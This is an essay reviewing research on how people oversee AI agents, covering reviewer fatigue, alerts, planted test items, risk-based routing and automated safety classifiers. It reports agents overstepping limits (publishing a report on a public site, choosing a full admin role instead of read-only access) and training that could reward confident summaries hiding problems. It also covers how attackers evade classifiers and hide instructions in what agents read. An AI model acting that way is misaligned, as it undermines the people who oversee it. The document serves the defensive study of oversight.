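Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage outlasts a single session. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" applies Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents. An agent takes over the work that used to exercise its supervisor's judgment and leaves the supervisor with a long series of approvals. The supervisor gradually becomes less able to judge the agent, and so approves more of its actions without proper scrutiny.

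Developers describe something similar. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took a long time, because the developer had not written the code. A participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

The evidence for a lasting decline in ability is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Anthropic's experiment covered single sessions, and much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns older automation or other uses of AI, such as essay writing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents was not associated with the number of defects people resolved. This is some evidence against a large loss of ability, but a study of 36 people could easily have missed a moderate one, and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. A convincing test would follow the same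 supervisors for months and regularly measure how well they detect errors.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that approving an agent's actions is harder than evaluating search results, because the agent asks for permission partway through a plan that the person has to keep track of. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. The first reply is persuasive about the difficulty, but it does not rule out adaptation. Developers have already changed how they supervise agents, for example by agreeing on plans in advance and approving fewer individual steps.

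Fatigue causes a further problem when developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate their models. A tired supervisor is more likely to accept a fluent, confident summary. If training counts that acceptance as success, it will favour agents that produce such summaries, making problems even harder for supervisors to notice.

By Anthropic's figures, people approve about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 prompts. If they approve 97% of safe commands throughout, an approval would be modest evidence early on that a command is safe, and almost no evidence after 50 prompts. Mitchell and colleagues do not establish that any company trains its agents on unfiltered approvals. A company that wanted to train on approvals could first plant known dangerous commands and discard the approvals of people who approved them.

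## Displays, alerts and training meant to keep reviewers attentive

A developer who approves a dangerous command may have been absorbed in something else, or may have read the command and trusted the agent anyway. Designers use alerts and display changes to redirect attention that is stuck on one thing. They use confidence displays, explanations and some kinds of training to match trust to what the system can do. Planted test items, breaks and better handovers might help with both problems. Many of these remedies require extra effort, and an overloaded supervisor has little to spare.

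### Alerts in another sense

Multiple resource theory predicts that an audible alert will interfere less with a visual task than another message on the screen would. But mental load also makes people miss sounds, as the alarm experiments with simulated air traffic showed. Begault and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people missed more sounds during a demanding visual search, even though they had good reason to expect them.

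Audible alerts that reviewers notice interrupt their other work. Colcombe points out that even a person who only checks whether an alert is real has to find their place again afterwards. If each check takes 20 seconds and getting back into the original task takes another 40, thirty alerts an hour would use up half the hour, with only ten minutes of that spent on the checks.

Visual alerts can also work without being disruptive. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared several designs during a supervisory task. Two intrusive designs impaired the main task, while a simple animated box caught people's attention without impairing it. For someone running several coding agents, it would make sense to save sounds for urgent requests, because they would soon start to ignore a chime that played for every routine one.

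### Removing the display that holds attention

Adding an alarm does little for someone who is not taking in alarms. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, instead tried removing what the person was looking at. Their 23 participants steered a real ground robot using the view from its camera and had to read the writing on a target. While they did this, the experimenters triggered a low-battery procedure that made the robot return to base by itself.

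For 12 participants, the only signs of the battery failure were an orange battery icon with a message, a flashing mode indicator and a new mission status. Eight of them kept trying to read the target and said afterwards that they had noticed none of these changes. For the other 11, the interface also blanked the camera view for one second, then showed an explanation in its place for three seconds. The view then returned with the explanation overlaid for three more seconds. All 11 noticed the failure. Ten let the robot go home, and one decided to carry on, believing the battery would last.

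Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, even in groups this small. But these participants also got a large explanation in the middle of their view, which might have worked nearly as well without the blanking. The robot stopped while the message was showing, so nobody lost control of it by reading. A coding agent can usually pause like this, but an aircraft can't.

Removing a display can disrupt the work it supports. *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) describes an earlier air traffic experiment in which removing the display made people respond much faster to an alarm, but they returned to the main task more slowly and did it less well. Saint-Lot and colleagues therefore tested a milder version, a faint orange-red flash that covers the whole screen for 0.3 seconds and leaves everything readable. Twenty-two experienced air traffic controllers each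 handled two demanding 15-minute scenarios, one with the flash and one without. They caught 69.4% of conflict alerts with the flash and 57.9% without it, and the flash cut their average response time from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. They did no worse on the main task and rated their workload about the same.

The controllers had not been told about the flash, and only half of them worked out what it was for. The others took it for a fault or a deliberate distraction. With the flash, those who understood it caught 91.7% of alerts and the others caught 47.0%. A short briefing may not bring everyone up to 91.7%, because the controllers who understood the flash were probably better at noticing alerts to begin with. Those who misread it caught about as many alerts without it, so, judging from the overall averages, those who understood it would have caught roughly 69% without it. Saint-Lot and colleagues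 warn that people may get used to the flash if they see it often.

Both methods depend on software that can already identify what the person is missing. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026) considers a system that would instead infer tunnelling from a person's gaze and blinking, then dim whatever they had looked at for too long. Its example is a bassist who stares at the band leader. The bassist needs to look at other things too, but dimming the leader would hide someone they still need to see. If the bassist then stared at something else, the system would dim that too. Nobody has built this system yet, but a developer would face the same problem, because they may need to see the bug they have been looking at for twenty minutes.

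### Alarms that state how likely a problem is

A graded alarm indicates how likely a problem is instead of only whether there is one. In principle, this lets people interrupt their work for the alerts that deserve it. The potential gain can be seen in the settings that *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) used for a baggage scanner with 90% accuracy. In 100 bags, a two-level alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") would make ten mistakes, with no sign of where they were. A four-level alarm would also make ten, but six of them would be among the 16 bags it labelled "Warning" or "Possible safe", so a screener could find most of the mistakes by looking hardest at those bags.

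In Zhou's study, eighteen students judged X-ray images with both a two-level and a four-level alarm, with up to nine seconds per image. The six students whose system was 90% accurate did significantly worse with the four-level alarm. Their sensitivity (d′) with it averaged 1.87, well below the 2.56 of the system alone. There was no significant difference between the alarms when the system was 70% or 80% accurate. The extra levels may have led the students to second-guess good advice. But with only six students at each level of accuracy, one or two confused people could have affected the result.

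Wiczorek and Manzey reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) that people with two tasks did better at both when the alarm was graded than when it had only two levels. Participants also trusted the graded alarm more and complied with it more often. Letting them check the underlying data improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but it hurt their performance on the other task only when the alarm had two levels. Presumably the grades helped people decide which alerts to check.

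Zhou's students had no other task, so they could not have gained this benefit. Colcombe's participants also had two tasks, but a three-stage alert did not reduce the harm that false alarms did to their other work, so a lack of competing work cannot explain every disappointing result. Graded alarms are promising for busy supervisors, but a designer should test a particular version before relying on it.

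### Showing the system's confidence

Confidence displays show how sure an AI is of each piece of advice. People can then trust advice more when the AI reports 95% confidence, and check it when the AI reports 60%. This improves the resolution of their trust, meaning how closely it follows differences in the AI's reliability, provided the reported confidence is accurate and people use it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested confidence displays and explanations on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Judging by the reported scores, the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly.

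| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities made people more sceptical but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The share of wrong predictions they recovered from rose by 7.5 percentage points, and the share of right predictions they agreed with fell by the same amount. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, their accuracy fell slightly.

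An AI can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person. That would correct overtrust, but it helps overall only if the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong, because hedging every answer equally would also make people trust its correct answers less.

### Why explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers

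The AI explanations in the LSAT experiment helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated a situation in which people could not verify the answer. They showed people a language model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning traces and the explanations written afterwards instead made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

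This can happen because a language model can usually argue for a wrong answer about as fluently as for a right one. If the explanation would be equally good either way, it is no evidence that the answer is correct. Readers may still treat it as evidence, especially if it is coherent. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work in which people responded more to how consistent a model's answers were than to whether they were correct.

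The two experiments may differ because LSAT questions contain most of the information a reader needs to check an argument. An explanation can point to the relevant step, and a bad explanation can expose the model's mistake. A developer reading about an unfamiliar database lacks that information. If this is right, an explanation is most useful when it makes checking easier. For example, an agent could link its claim that a file is unused to a search the developer can run.

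*Is That Clear?* cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject more of its wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. An overloaded supervisor, though, would have to read two arguments instead of one and still decide between them.

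### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. This effect is called anchoring, and Mitchell and colleagues list it among the obstacles to overseeing agents. One remedy is to make people commit to an answer first. A radiologist might enter a diagnosis before the AI's reading appears, which also leaves a record of where the two disagreed.

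A cognitive forcing function is a step that slows people down to make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. The steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

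Researchers have adapted these steps for language models. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes versions that make people read the source material, highlight parts of it or form their own view before they see the model's output. It also cites studies in which forcing functions worsened automation bias, and links this to alert fatigue among physicians. A busy doctor who has to fill in a box before every AI reading may soon type anything just to dismiss it.

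The best evidence for answering first under time pressure comes from Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, in which an aid reduced the harm from hurrying only if people saw its advice after making their own assessment. But committing early does not reliably protect people from bad advice. The data analysts in Anthropic's trial often switched to the agent's option even after stating a different preference. People who hold firmly to their first answer may also keep it when it is wrong.

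Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output removes much of the AI's benefit, because they have to do the work themselves. If a radiologist takes four minutes to read a scan alone and two to check an AI's reading, requiring an independent reading halves the number of scans they can handle, not counting the time to compare the two readings. The method is also hard to apply to a coding agent's permission requests, since the developer cannot predict which command the agent will propose. The developer could instead list beforehand which files the agent should change, then check its changes against that list.

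### Practising with the system's failures

People who have never seen a system fail tend to trust it too much, so training could show them its failures in advance. This might help, since pilots in the simulator studies missed fewer events outside the cockpit once they had encountered an unexpected one. But Colcombe cites studies in which people still relied too much on automation after its first miss.

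The robot experiment shows that rehearsing a failure once can do little to help people notice it later. Dehais and colleagues told every participant that the battery might run low, what the screen would show and what to do about it. Each participant practised detecting and managing the failure once, and the researchers checked that they understood the procedure. Minutes later, eight of the 12 participants without the special display failed to notice the low battery, although they knew how to respond to it.

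The experiment did not compare trained people with untrained ones, so the rehearsal may have helped some of the four who noticed. More practice might have helped more people. But the result suggests that training aimed at trust will not necessarily prevent tunnelling. Begault and colleagues took a step towards training that targets tunnelling directly by developing their touchpad task, partly so that pilots could measure their own fixation and work out ways to avoid it. Their experiments, with 16 people in total, tested ways to induce tunnelling but did not test whether practice reduces it.

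Training on AI agents' failures also goes out of date. A developer who learned last year that an agent invents the names of software packages may still be watching for that error after an update has replaced it with subtler ones. The benefit can fade quickly, too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a single task with correct code seemed to undo the extra vigilance that followed a visible failure. If this holds more widely, supervisors need regular reminders more than a single course.

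### Planted test items

Airports provide such reminders by adding fake threats to real baggage images. As Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a realistic image of a threat while a screener inspects real bags. If the screener does not respond in time, they get a message that they missed a planted image. They also get a message after catching one or after raising an alarm when none was planted.

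Planted problems could reduce both attentional tunnelling and miscalibrated trust. According to the SEEV model, making problems more frequent should draw attention back to a neglected task. Telling reviewers which planted problems they missed also shows them how much they overlook, which they would otherwise rarely discover.

Signal detection theory also predicts that supervisors who respond to how often they see a problem will reject requests on weaker evidence when harmful ones are planted. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, sound requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Adding 20 planted requests lowers the ratio to 999 to 21, or about 48 to 1.

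That would stop more harmful requests but also more sound ones. The supervisor in the earlier example caught about 56% of harmful requests with a 1% false-alarm rate, or 80% with a 5% rate. Over 1,000 real requests, moving from the first threshold to the second would stop an additional 0.24 harmful requests and wrongly reject about 40 more sound ones, or about 170 wrong rejections for each additional harmful request stopped. This tradeoff could be worthwhile if the harm were losing a live database, but not if it were a misnamed file.

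The supervisor also has to deal with the planted items, and 20 of them at two minutes each would take 40 minutes. Using fewer saves time but makes it harder to measure an individual's performance. If a supervisor's true hit rate is 80%, a score based on 20 items will typically fall within about 18 percentage points of it, compared with about 8 for 100 items.

Planted items have so far been most useful for measuring attention. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts flagged only 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. Reviewers can therefore miss subtle errors even when errors are common.

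The experts also did not always act on what they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An organisation that planted errors would therefore need to record whether people corrected the result as well as whether they disagreed with the AI.

Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per person in its experiment with 1,053 testers, to measure their scrutiny rather than restore it. Planting commands regularly might help restore scrutiny among developers using coding agents, but the commands would have to look like an agent's real mistakes. If every planted command deletes a database, developers may learn to look for deletions and still approve a command that sends a password to the wrong server. The tool would also have to prevent test commands from running when developers approve them.

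### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are meant to restore attention, and rotation hands the work to someone fresh. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter about security research, performance on a very demanding watching task can start to fall after five to ten minutes. It also reports a study in which working airport screeners, tested with planted images, performed worse after ten minutes when workload was high.

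This suggests that break schedules should depend on workload as well as time. A developer who has spent ten minutes answering requests from four agents may need a break sooner than one who has spent an hour with a single agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue, but they have not tested these proposals.

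A break cannot help much if people miss most problems from the start, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new supervisor has to learn what the agent has been doing. If catching up takes three minutes and people swap every 20, the organisation loses 15% of its reviewing time, and the new supervisor is most likely to misunderstand the agent during those three minutes.

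### The Army handover experiment

A supervisor can also hand work to the automation when there is too much to do, and take it back later. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two ways to manage these handovers, run at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios as instructed, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks.

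Software estimated each aviator's workload from what the tasks demanded at each moment. When the estimated workload was too high, the software picked a task to automate, and when it was too low, the software picked one to give back. With voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest the handover and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handovers, the software made the handover and the aviator could not override it.

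The researchers also varied the display's transparency. The transparent display had a panel that showed the workload estimate and the handover thresholds, and let aviators adjust some of the software's decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches. Each aviator did a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, in varying orders. The automation was designed to score about 80% on most tasks.

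Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and that voluntary handovers improved awareness and trust. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. Their averages support only part of these claims. In the table below, higher scores are better for the lights, radio, multitasking, comprehension and projection.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
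|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated trust in performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

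The aviators rated their workload about the same in all four conditions. With the transparent display, they multitasked more efficiently, responded better to the warning lights and predicted what would happen next more accurately. Vogl and colleagues describe all three differences as favouring the opaque display. This may be because they combined many measures into composite scores, which can show that two conditions differ without showing which is better. Comprehension was lower with the transparent display, but these results do not justify hiding information from busy supervisors.

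The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and radio scores were also much higher when handovers were voluntary. However, one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People are more likely to remember a switch they flipped themselves, so part of the improvement may be memory of their own actions and not a better understanding of the situation. Aviators also did slightly worse on questions about the display's immediate state when handovers were voluntary.

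The trust result is the hardest to interpret. Aviators' ratings of the automation barely differed between conditions. The clearest difference was that they spent less time looking at the automated fuel task after a voluntary handover. Vogl and colleagues count this as better-calibrated trust. But the automation was far from perfect, and they did not report whether the aviators caught its mistakes, so looking at it less could equally have been complacency.

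Voluntary handovers also work only if the supervisor notices the suggestion. A supervisor absorbed in a hard problem most needs help but may overlook a switch that changes colour. Vogl and colleagues cite the argument that forced handovers can be vital when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond. Gaube and colleagues consider taking over from a failing AI the least demanding form of effective oversight, but the supervisor still needs enough situation awareness to do it safely. A sensible compromise would let the supervisor choose in ordinary conditions and force a change only in an emergency, with a clear explanation.

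### When the remedy adds to the load

Confidence displays, two-sided explanations, forcing functions and planted items all require supervisors to read, think or do more. Suppose 50 items arrive every hour and a supervisor spends 72 seconds on each, catching half of the problems. A forcing step that adds 30 seconds per item would leave time to check only 35 of them. The supervisor would then have to catch 71% of the problems in those 35 items to catch as many as before. A step that raised the hit rate from 50% to 65% would therefore improve results in an experiment with unlimited time, but would let more problems through under this hourly workload.

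An organisation can avoid this by giving supervisors more time, or by reserving the most demanding steps for the decisions that need them. It can also make checking easier, for example by linking to the relevant evidence. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile. Making checks quicker should have a similar effect, because checking then becomes worthwhile at a lower error rate.

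Researchers have tested many of the remedies for tunnelling on busy people. The air traffic controllers faced heavy traffic, the robot operators had an absorbing task, and Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had two tasks. The Army aviators had four, although they were well rested and each session lasted only ten minutes. The airport screeners were studied at work, under high load.

Remedies for miscalibrated trust have been tested this way much less often. The LSAT experiment and the one by Palod and colleagues examined single decisions without a competing task, and most tests of forcing functions for language models were similar. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments are an exception, but they used short deadlines instead of a long queue of work. It is therefore unclear whether someone with 40 requests waiting would read the arguments for and against each one.

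The evidence also varies in how relevant it is to current AI. The 2026 experiments on explanations used language models, but the best evidence on graded alarms and on removing displays comes from robots, radar screens and simple laboratory tasks. No experiment described here tested whether any of these remedies helps people catch dangerous actions while they supervise several AI agents at once.

| Remedy | Target | Best evidence | Cost |
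|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in another sense | Tunnelling | Sounds draw attention quickly (Colcombe), but people under load miss many of them | Interrupts other work |
| Removing or flashing the display | Tunnelling | 11 of 11 noticed a failure that 8 of 12 others missed (Dehais and colleagues); a flash raised detection from 58% to 69% under heavy traffic (Saint-Lot and colleagues) | Removal can disrupt the main task; people may misread a flash |
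| Graded alarms | Tunnelling | Better results on two simultaneous tasks (Wiczorek and Manzey); worse results on one task with an accurate system (Zhou) | More labels to interpret |
| Confidence displays | Miscalibrated trust | More scepticism but no gain in accuracy (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) | Can reduce acceptance of good advice |
| Explanations | Miscalibrated trust | Arguments for and against helped people who could not verify answers (Palod and colleagues) | More reading; one-sided explanations can increase overtrust |
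| Answering first | Miscalibrated trust | Reduced the harm from time pressure in luggage screening (Rieger and Manzey) | The supervisor does much of the work again |
| Practising with failures | Miscalibrated trust | One rehearsal did not stop 8 of 12 people from missing a failure (Dehais and colleagues) | Training time; lessons go out of date |
| Planted test items | Both | Good for measuring misses (Hofer and Schwaninger; *EduPanel*); less evidence that they restore attention | Extra items and more false alarms |
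| Breaks and rotation | Both | Screeners' performance fell after ten minutes under high load (CASRA) | Lost time; new supervisors must catch up |
| Voluntary handovers | Both | Better comprehension among aviators with four tasks (Vogl and colleagues) | An overloaded person may miss the suggestion |

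## Deciding which decisions a human should review

Alerts, explanations and training do not reduce the number of decisions a supervisor has to handle, but an organisation can do so by working out which ones need human review.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Five of them each have a 10% chance of causing harm, and the other 95 each have a 0.1% chance. If every harm is equally bad, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.595, with 0.5 from the risky five and 0.095 from the rest. A reviewer with half an hour could spend 18 seconds on each action, but such hurried checks might catch only 15% of harmful actions, roughly the rate among the testers in Anthropic's experiment. If the reviewer instead spent six minutes on each of the risky five and caught 80% of the harmful actions among them, the review would stop 0.4 of the expected 0.595 harmful actions, or 67%.

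Reviewing only the risky five would be the better plan even if the reviewer caught just 18% of the harmful actions among them, because those five carry 84% of the expected harm. The reviewer would also have more reason to expect a problem, since one in ten of the actions they saw would be harmful instead of one in 168. But the other 95 actions, which carry 16% of the expected harm, would go ahead without human review.

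### When the risk ranking is wrong

Selective review depends on knowing which five actions are risky. The table shows what happens if the reviewer still checks five actions carefully, but the ranking mistakenly includes some harmless-looking ones.

| Risky actions among the five reviewed | Expected harm stopped |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0 | Less than 1% |

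In this example, careful review of a few actions stops more harm than hurried review of everything if the ranking selects at least two of the five risky actions. Picking five actions at random would stop only 4% of the harm, so using a poor ranking can be much worse than reviewing everything in a hurry.

Ranking errors also tend to repeat. If the software rates every change to a billing system as routine, no reviewer will see those changes in this batch or the next. An attacker who learns how the ranking works can try to make a harmful action look routine.

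An organisation can look for such errors by carefully checking a random sample of the actions it ranked as safe. This will reveal a bad ranking fairly quickly, but confirming that a ranking is very good takes much longer. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of these actions are harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would have to check about 3,000 of them and find none harmful. At six minutes each, that would take 300 hours.

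### Routing by risk and by reversibility

Real harms differ in size, so a ranking should take account of the damage an action could do as well as how likely it is to go wrong. When review time is short, the best actions to check are those for which a minute of checking prevents the most loss:

value of a minute's review = chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error ÷ minutes the check takes.

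Suppose a reviewer's check catches 80% of errors. If a change to a test has a 10% chance of being wrong and would take one minute to check and five minutes to repair, checking it saves an average of 0.4 minutes of repair for each minute spent, which is not worthwhile. A command that touches a live database might have only a 0.1% chance of being wrong. But if it would take four minutes to check and 10,000 minutes to repair, each minute of checking saves an average of two. Checking the database command is therefore a better use of the reviewer's time, even though the command is 100 times less likely to be wrong.

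The harm an error does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A developer can reverse a file edit in seconds but can't recall a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. Routing decisions by reversibility lets an agent take reversible actions that a person reviews later, but requires a person's approval before irreversible ones.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes settings that partly follow this principle. One mode lets the agent read and edit files without asking, which suits a developer who will review the code anyway. Another skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, where a mistake cannot easily spread. By default, every mode requires approval for commands that the software recognises as deleting critical directories, but users can switch off that prompt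 in the mode that skips the other checks.

Whether a command can be undone often depends more on the situation than on the command itself. The command "git reset --hard" returns a project to its last saved state, which is harmless if there are no unsaved changes but can destroy a day's work if there are. Anthropic therefore gives its automated classifier the project's current status before such a command runs. The classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, because an upload that is ordinary when the destination is private is a leak when it is public.

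An organisation can also make more actions reversible, for example by taking a backup before each change or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A ten-minute delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the email until the next day, nor does a backup kept for 30 days if the error is found after 40.

### A proposal for routing by the reviewer's capacity

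Ranking actions by risk doesn't account for changes in how much the reviewer can handle. Conklin and colleagues want to account for these changes, and propose a system for the submarine technician described earlier, who has to watch for cyber alerts while tracking nearby vessels and planning for weapons use.

The system's two main estimates would be the risk of each AI finding and the technician's spare capacity. It would estimate risk from signals such as the model's confidence and the length of its reasoning, which also helps predict how long a person will need to review the finding. It would calculate spare capacity from data that the submarine already records. Being at periscope depth, tracking more than 15 vessels, making three manoeuvres within an hour or having a torpedo in the water would each indicate a high load, while sailing deep would indicate a low one. Wearable sensors have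 estimated workload with more than 90% accuracy in laboratories, but Conklin and colleagues consider them impractical on a submarine.

The system would then assign each finding one of four depths of review:

- handle it automatically and keep a record
- have the technician check only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- have the technician check all of the reasoning
- send it to a team on shore, if the submarine is able to communicate.

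As the technician got busier, a finding would need to be riskier to reach them. The system would lower that threshold when a separate estimate of exposure to attack rose, as it does when external communications are active. For instance, the system would hold back low-value alerts during a torpedo evasion with no outside connection, but show the technician more during a quiet period with communications open.

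Nobody has tested this system. Conklin and colleagues say their central claim, that data about the submarine's surroundings can predict how well a person reviews alerts, is still a hypothesis. They also say the thresholds need to be calibrated against recorded data and human performance. If data about the surroundings adds no predictive value beyond the model's own confidence, the proposal is ordinary routing by risk.

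The estimate of exposure is also flawed because it tracks current connections, and an intruder who got in during an earlier one may still be active after the submarine dives. An attacker might also manipulate the estimate of capacity. If they could make the technician appear overloaded by flooding the display, the system would hide more alerts. Conklin and colleagues exclude the volume of non-cyber alerts from their workload rules partly for this reason, but elsewhere they list alert volume among the inputs.

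When a reviewer is overloaded, the safest option for an AI agent is often to wait. A coding agent can leave a database change pending until the developer is free, and do other work in the meantime. But a submarine crew cannot postpone an attack on its network, so the proposal needs a way to determine what the technician can safely ignore.

### How filtering can encourage rubber-stamping

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy, in which the system handles more findings by itself whenever the technician is busy, could lead the technician to approve the rest without much thought. People are most prone to complacency when other tasks compete for their attention, which is also when the system would handle the most findings by itself.

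In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people blocked no more of the unrequested actions when a model had already removed many of the harmless ones. Filtering out harmless items makes problems more common among those that remain, which should encourage people to look harder. But reviewers may assume that the filter would have stopped anything truly dangerous, even when it is designed to pass dangerous items on to them.

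The proposal includes two protections. The system would record every finding it handled automatically, so that an auditor could later examine what the technician had not seen. It would also sometimes require the technician to review findings it could have handled itself. Conklin and colleagues expect these required reviews to keep people calibrated, partly because they prevent the automation from seeming constantly reliable. This fits the 1993 experiment in which people monitored an aid better when its reliability varied.

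Forced samples contain few real problems, however. Suppose the system handles 200 findings during a watch and sends the technician 5% of them. At two minutes each, those ten findings take 20 minutes to review. If one automatically handled finding in 1,000 is a real intrusion, the samples will include one about every 100 watches. The technician will mostly learn that the filter is right, which could increase their trust in it. The samples may still preserve skill and reveal serious faults in the filter, but planted problems would probably do more to keep the technician alert. It would be better to schedule either one for quiet periods.

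### The case for automated review

Software that chooses which actions a person reviews can also decide most of the other actions itself. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and the developer hears about a blocked action only if the agent needs help.

The most direct argument for automated review is that it caught more than human review in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Improving a classifier also improves the check for every user at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the company had not simply tuned the classifier to the test. It would be far harder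 to train thousands of developers to improve by as much.

Anthropic also describes actions that auto mode stopped during internal use. In one case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control. The vendor selected these examples, so they cannot show how often the classifier succeeds. But they illustrate errors that a hurried developer could easily approve, because each action looked like a way to finish the task.

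Automated review also leaves people more attention for the decisions they do review. A developer who doesn't have to answer 100 routine prompts can spend more time on the agent's plan or on a dangerous change.

### The case against it

An automated reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. If both are language models trained in similar ways, a misleading file name or a false comment in the code may fool both. Anthropic's experiment does not show how common this is, because the experimenters wrote the dangerous commands. The harder cases are actions an agent takes because it believes its user would want them, and an earlier version of the classifier missed some real examples.

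Shared blind spots are avoidable, though. In Shin's experiment, a second model recovered every finding the first had left out, because it had the original evidence and a broader question. A reviewer with different information is therefore likely to be more useful than a second copy of the agent reading the same material.

Determined attackers can test many versions of an attack against an automated check, and one that works will often work on every copy of that check. Suppose a classifier misses 7% of attacks and an attacker can make the agent attempt three different ones. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. Anthropic limits such attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. This brings in a person after repeated blocks, but not when the classifier has missed the attack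 entirely, which is when a second opinion would matter most.

In another test, the company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in the material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded without additional safeguards, so the result is much stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. The researchers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so people who could adapt their attacks to auto mode itself might do better. Human approval is a weak alternative, since few developers noticed a coding agent's sabotage in the experiment described earlier.

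Automated review also makes it less clear who is accountable. When a developer approves a command, the decision is clearly theirs, even if blaming them is unfair. If a classifier allows it instead, responsibility could lie with the developer who left auto mode on, the employer who permitted auto mode or the company that built it. An organisation can resolve this by naming someone to decide which actions skip human review and to answer for the results. That person has more control over the risk than a developer responding to the 80th prompt of the day.

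Loss of skill is harder to fix. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. Developers who see only the rare cases that a classifier cannot handle may be similarly out of practice. Hallsworth suggests having people deliberately practise some of the work that AI has taken over. The submarine proposal would preserve skill by sending the technician more findings when there is time to examine them. But answering routine prompts by reflex exercises little skill, so the risk of losing skill is a better argument for regular practice than for keeping every prompt.

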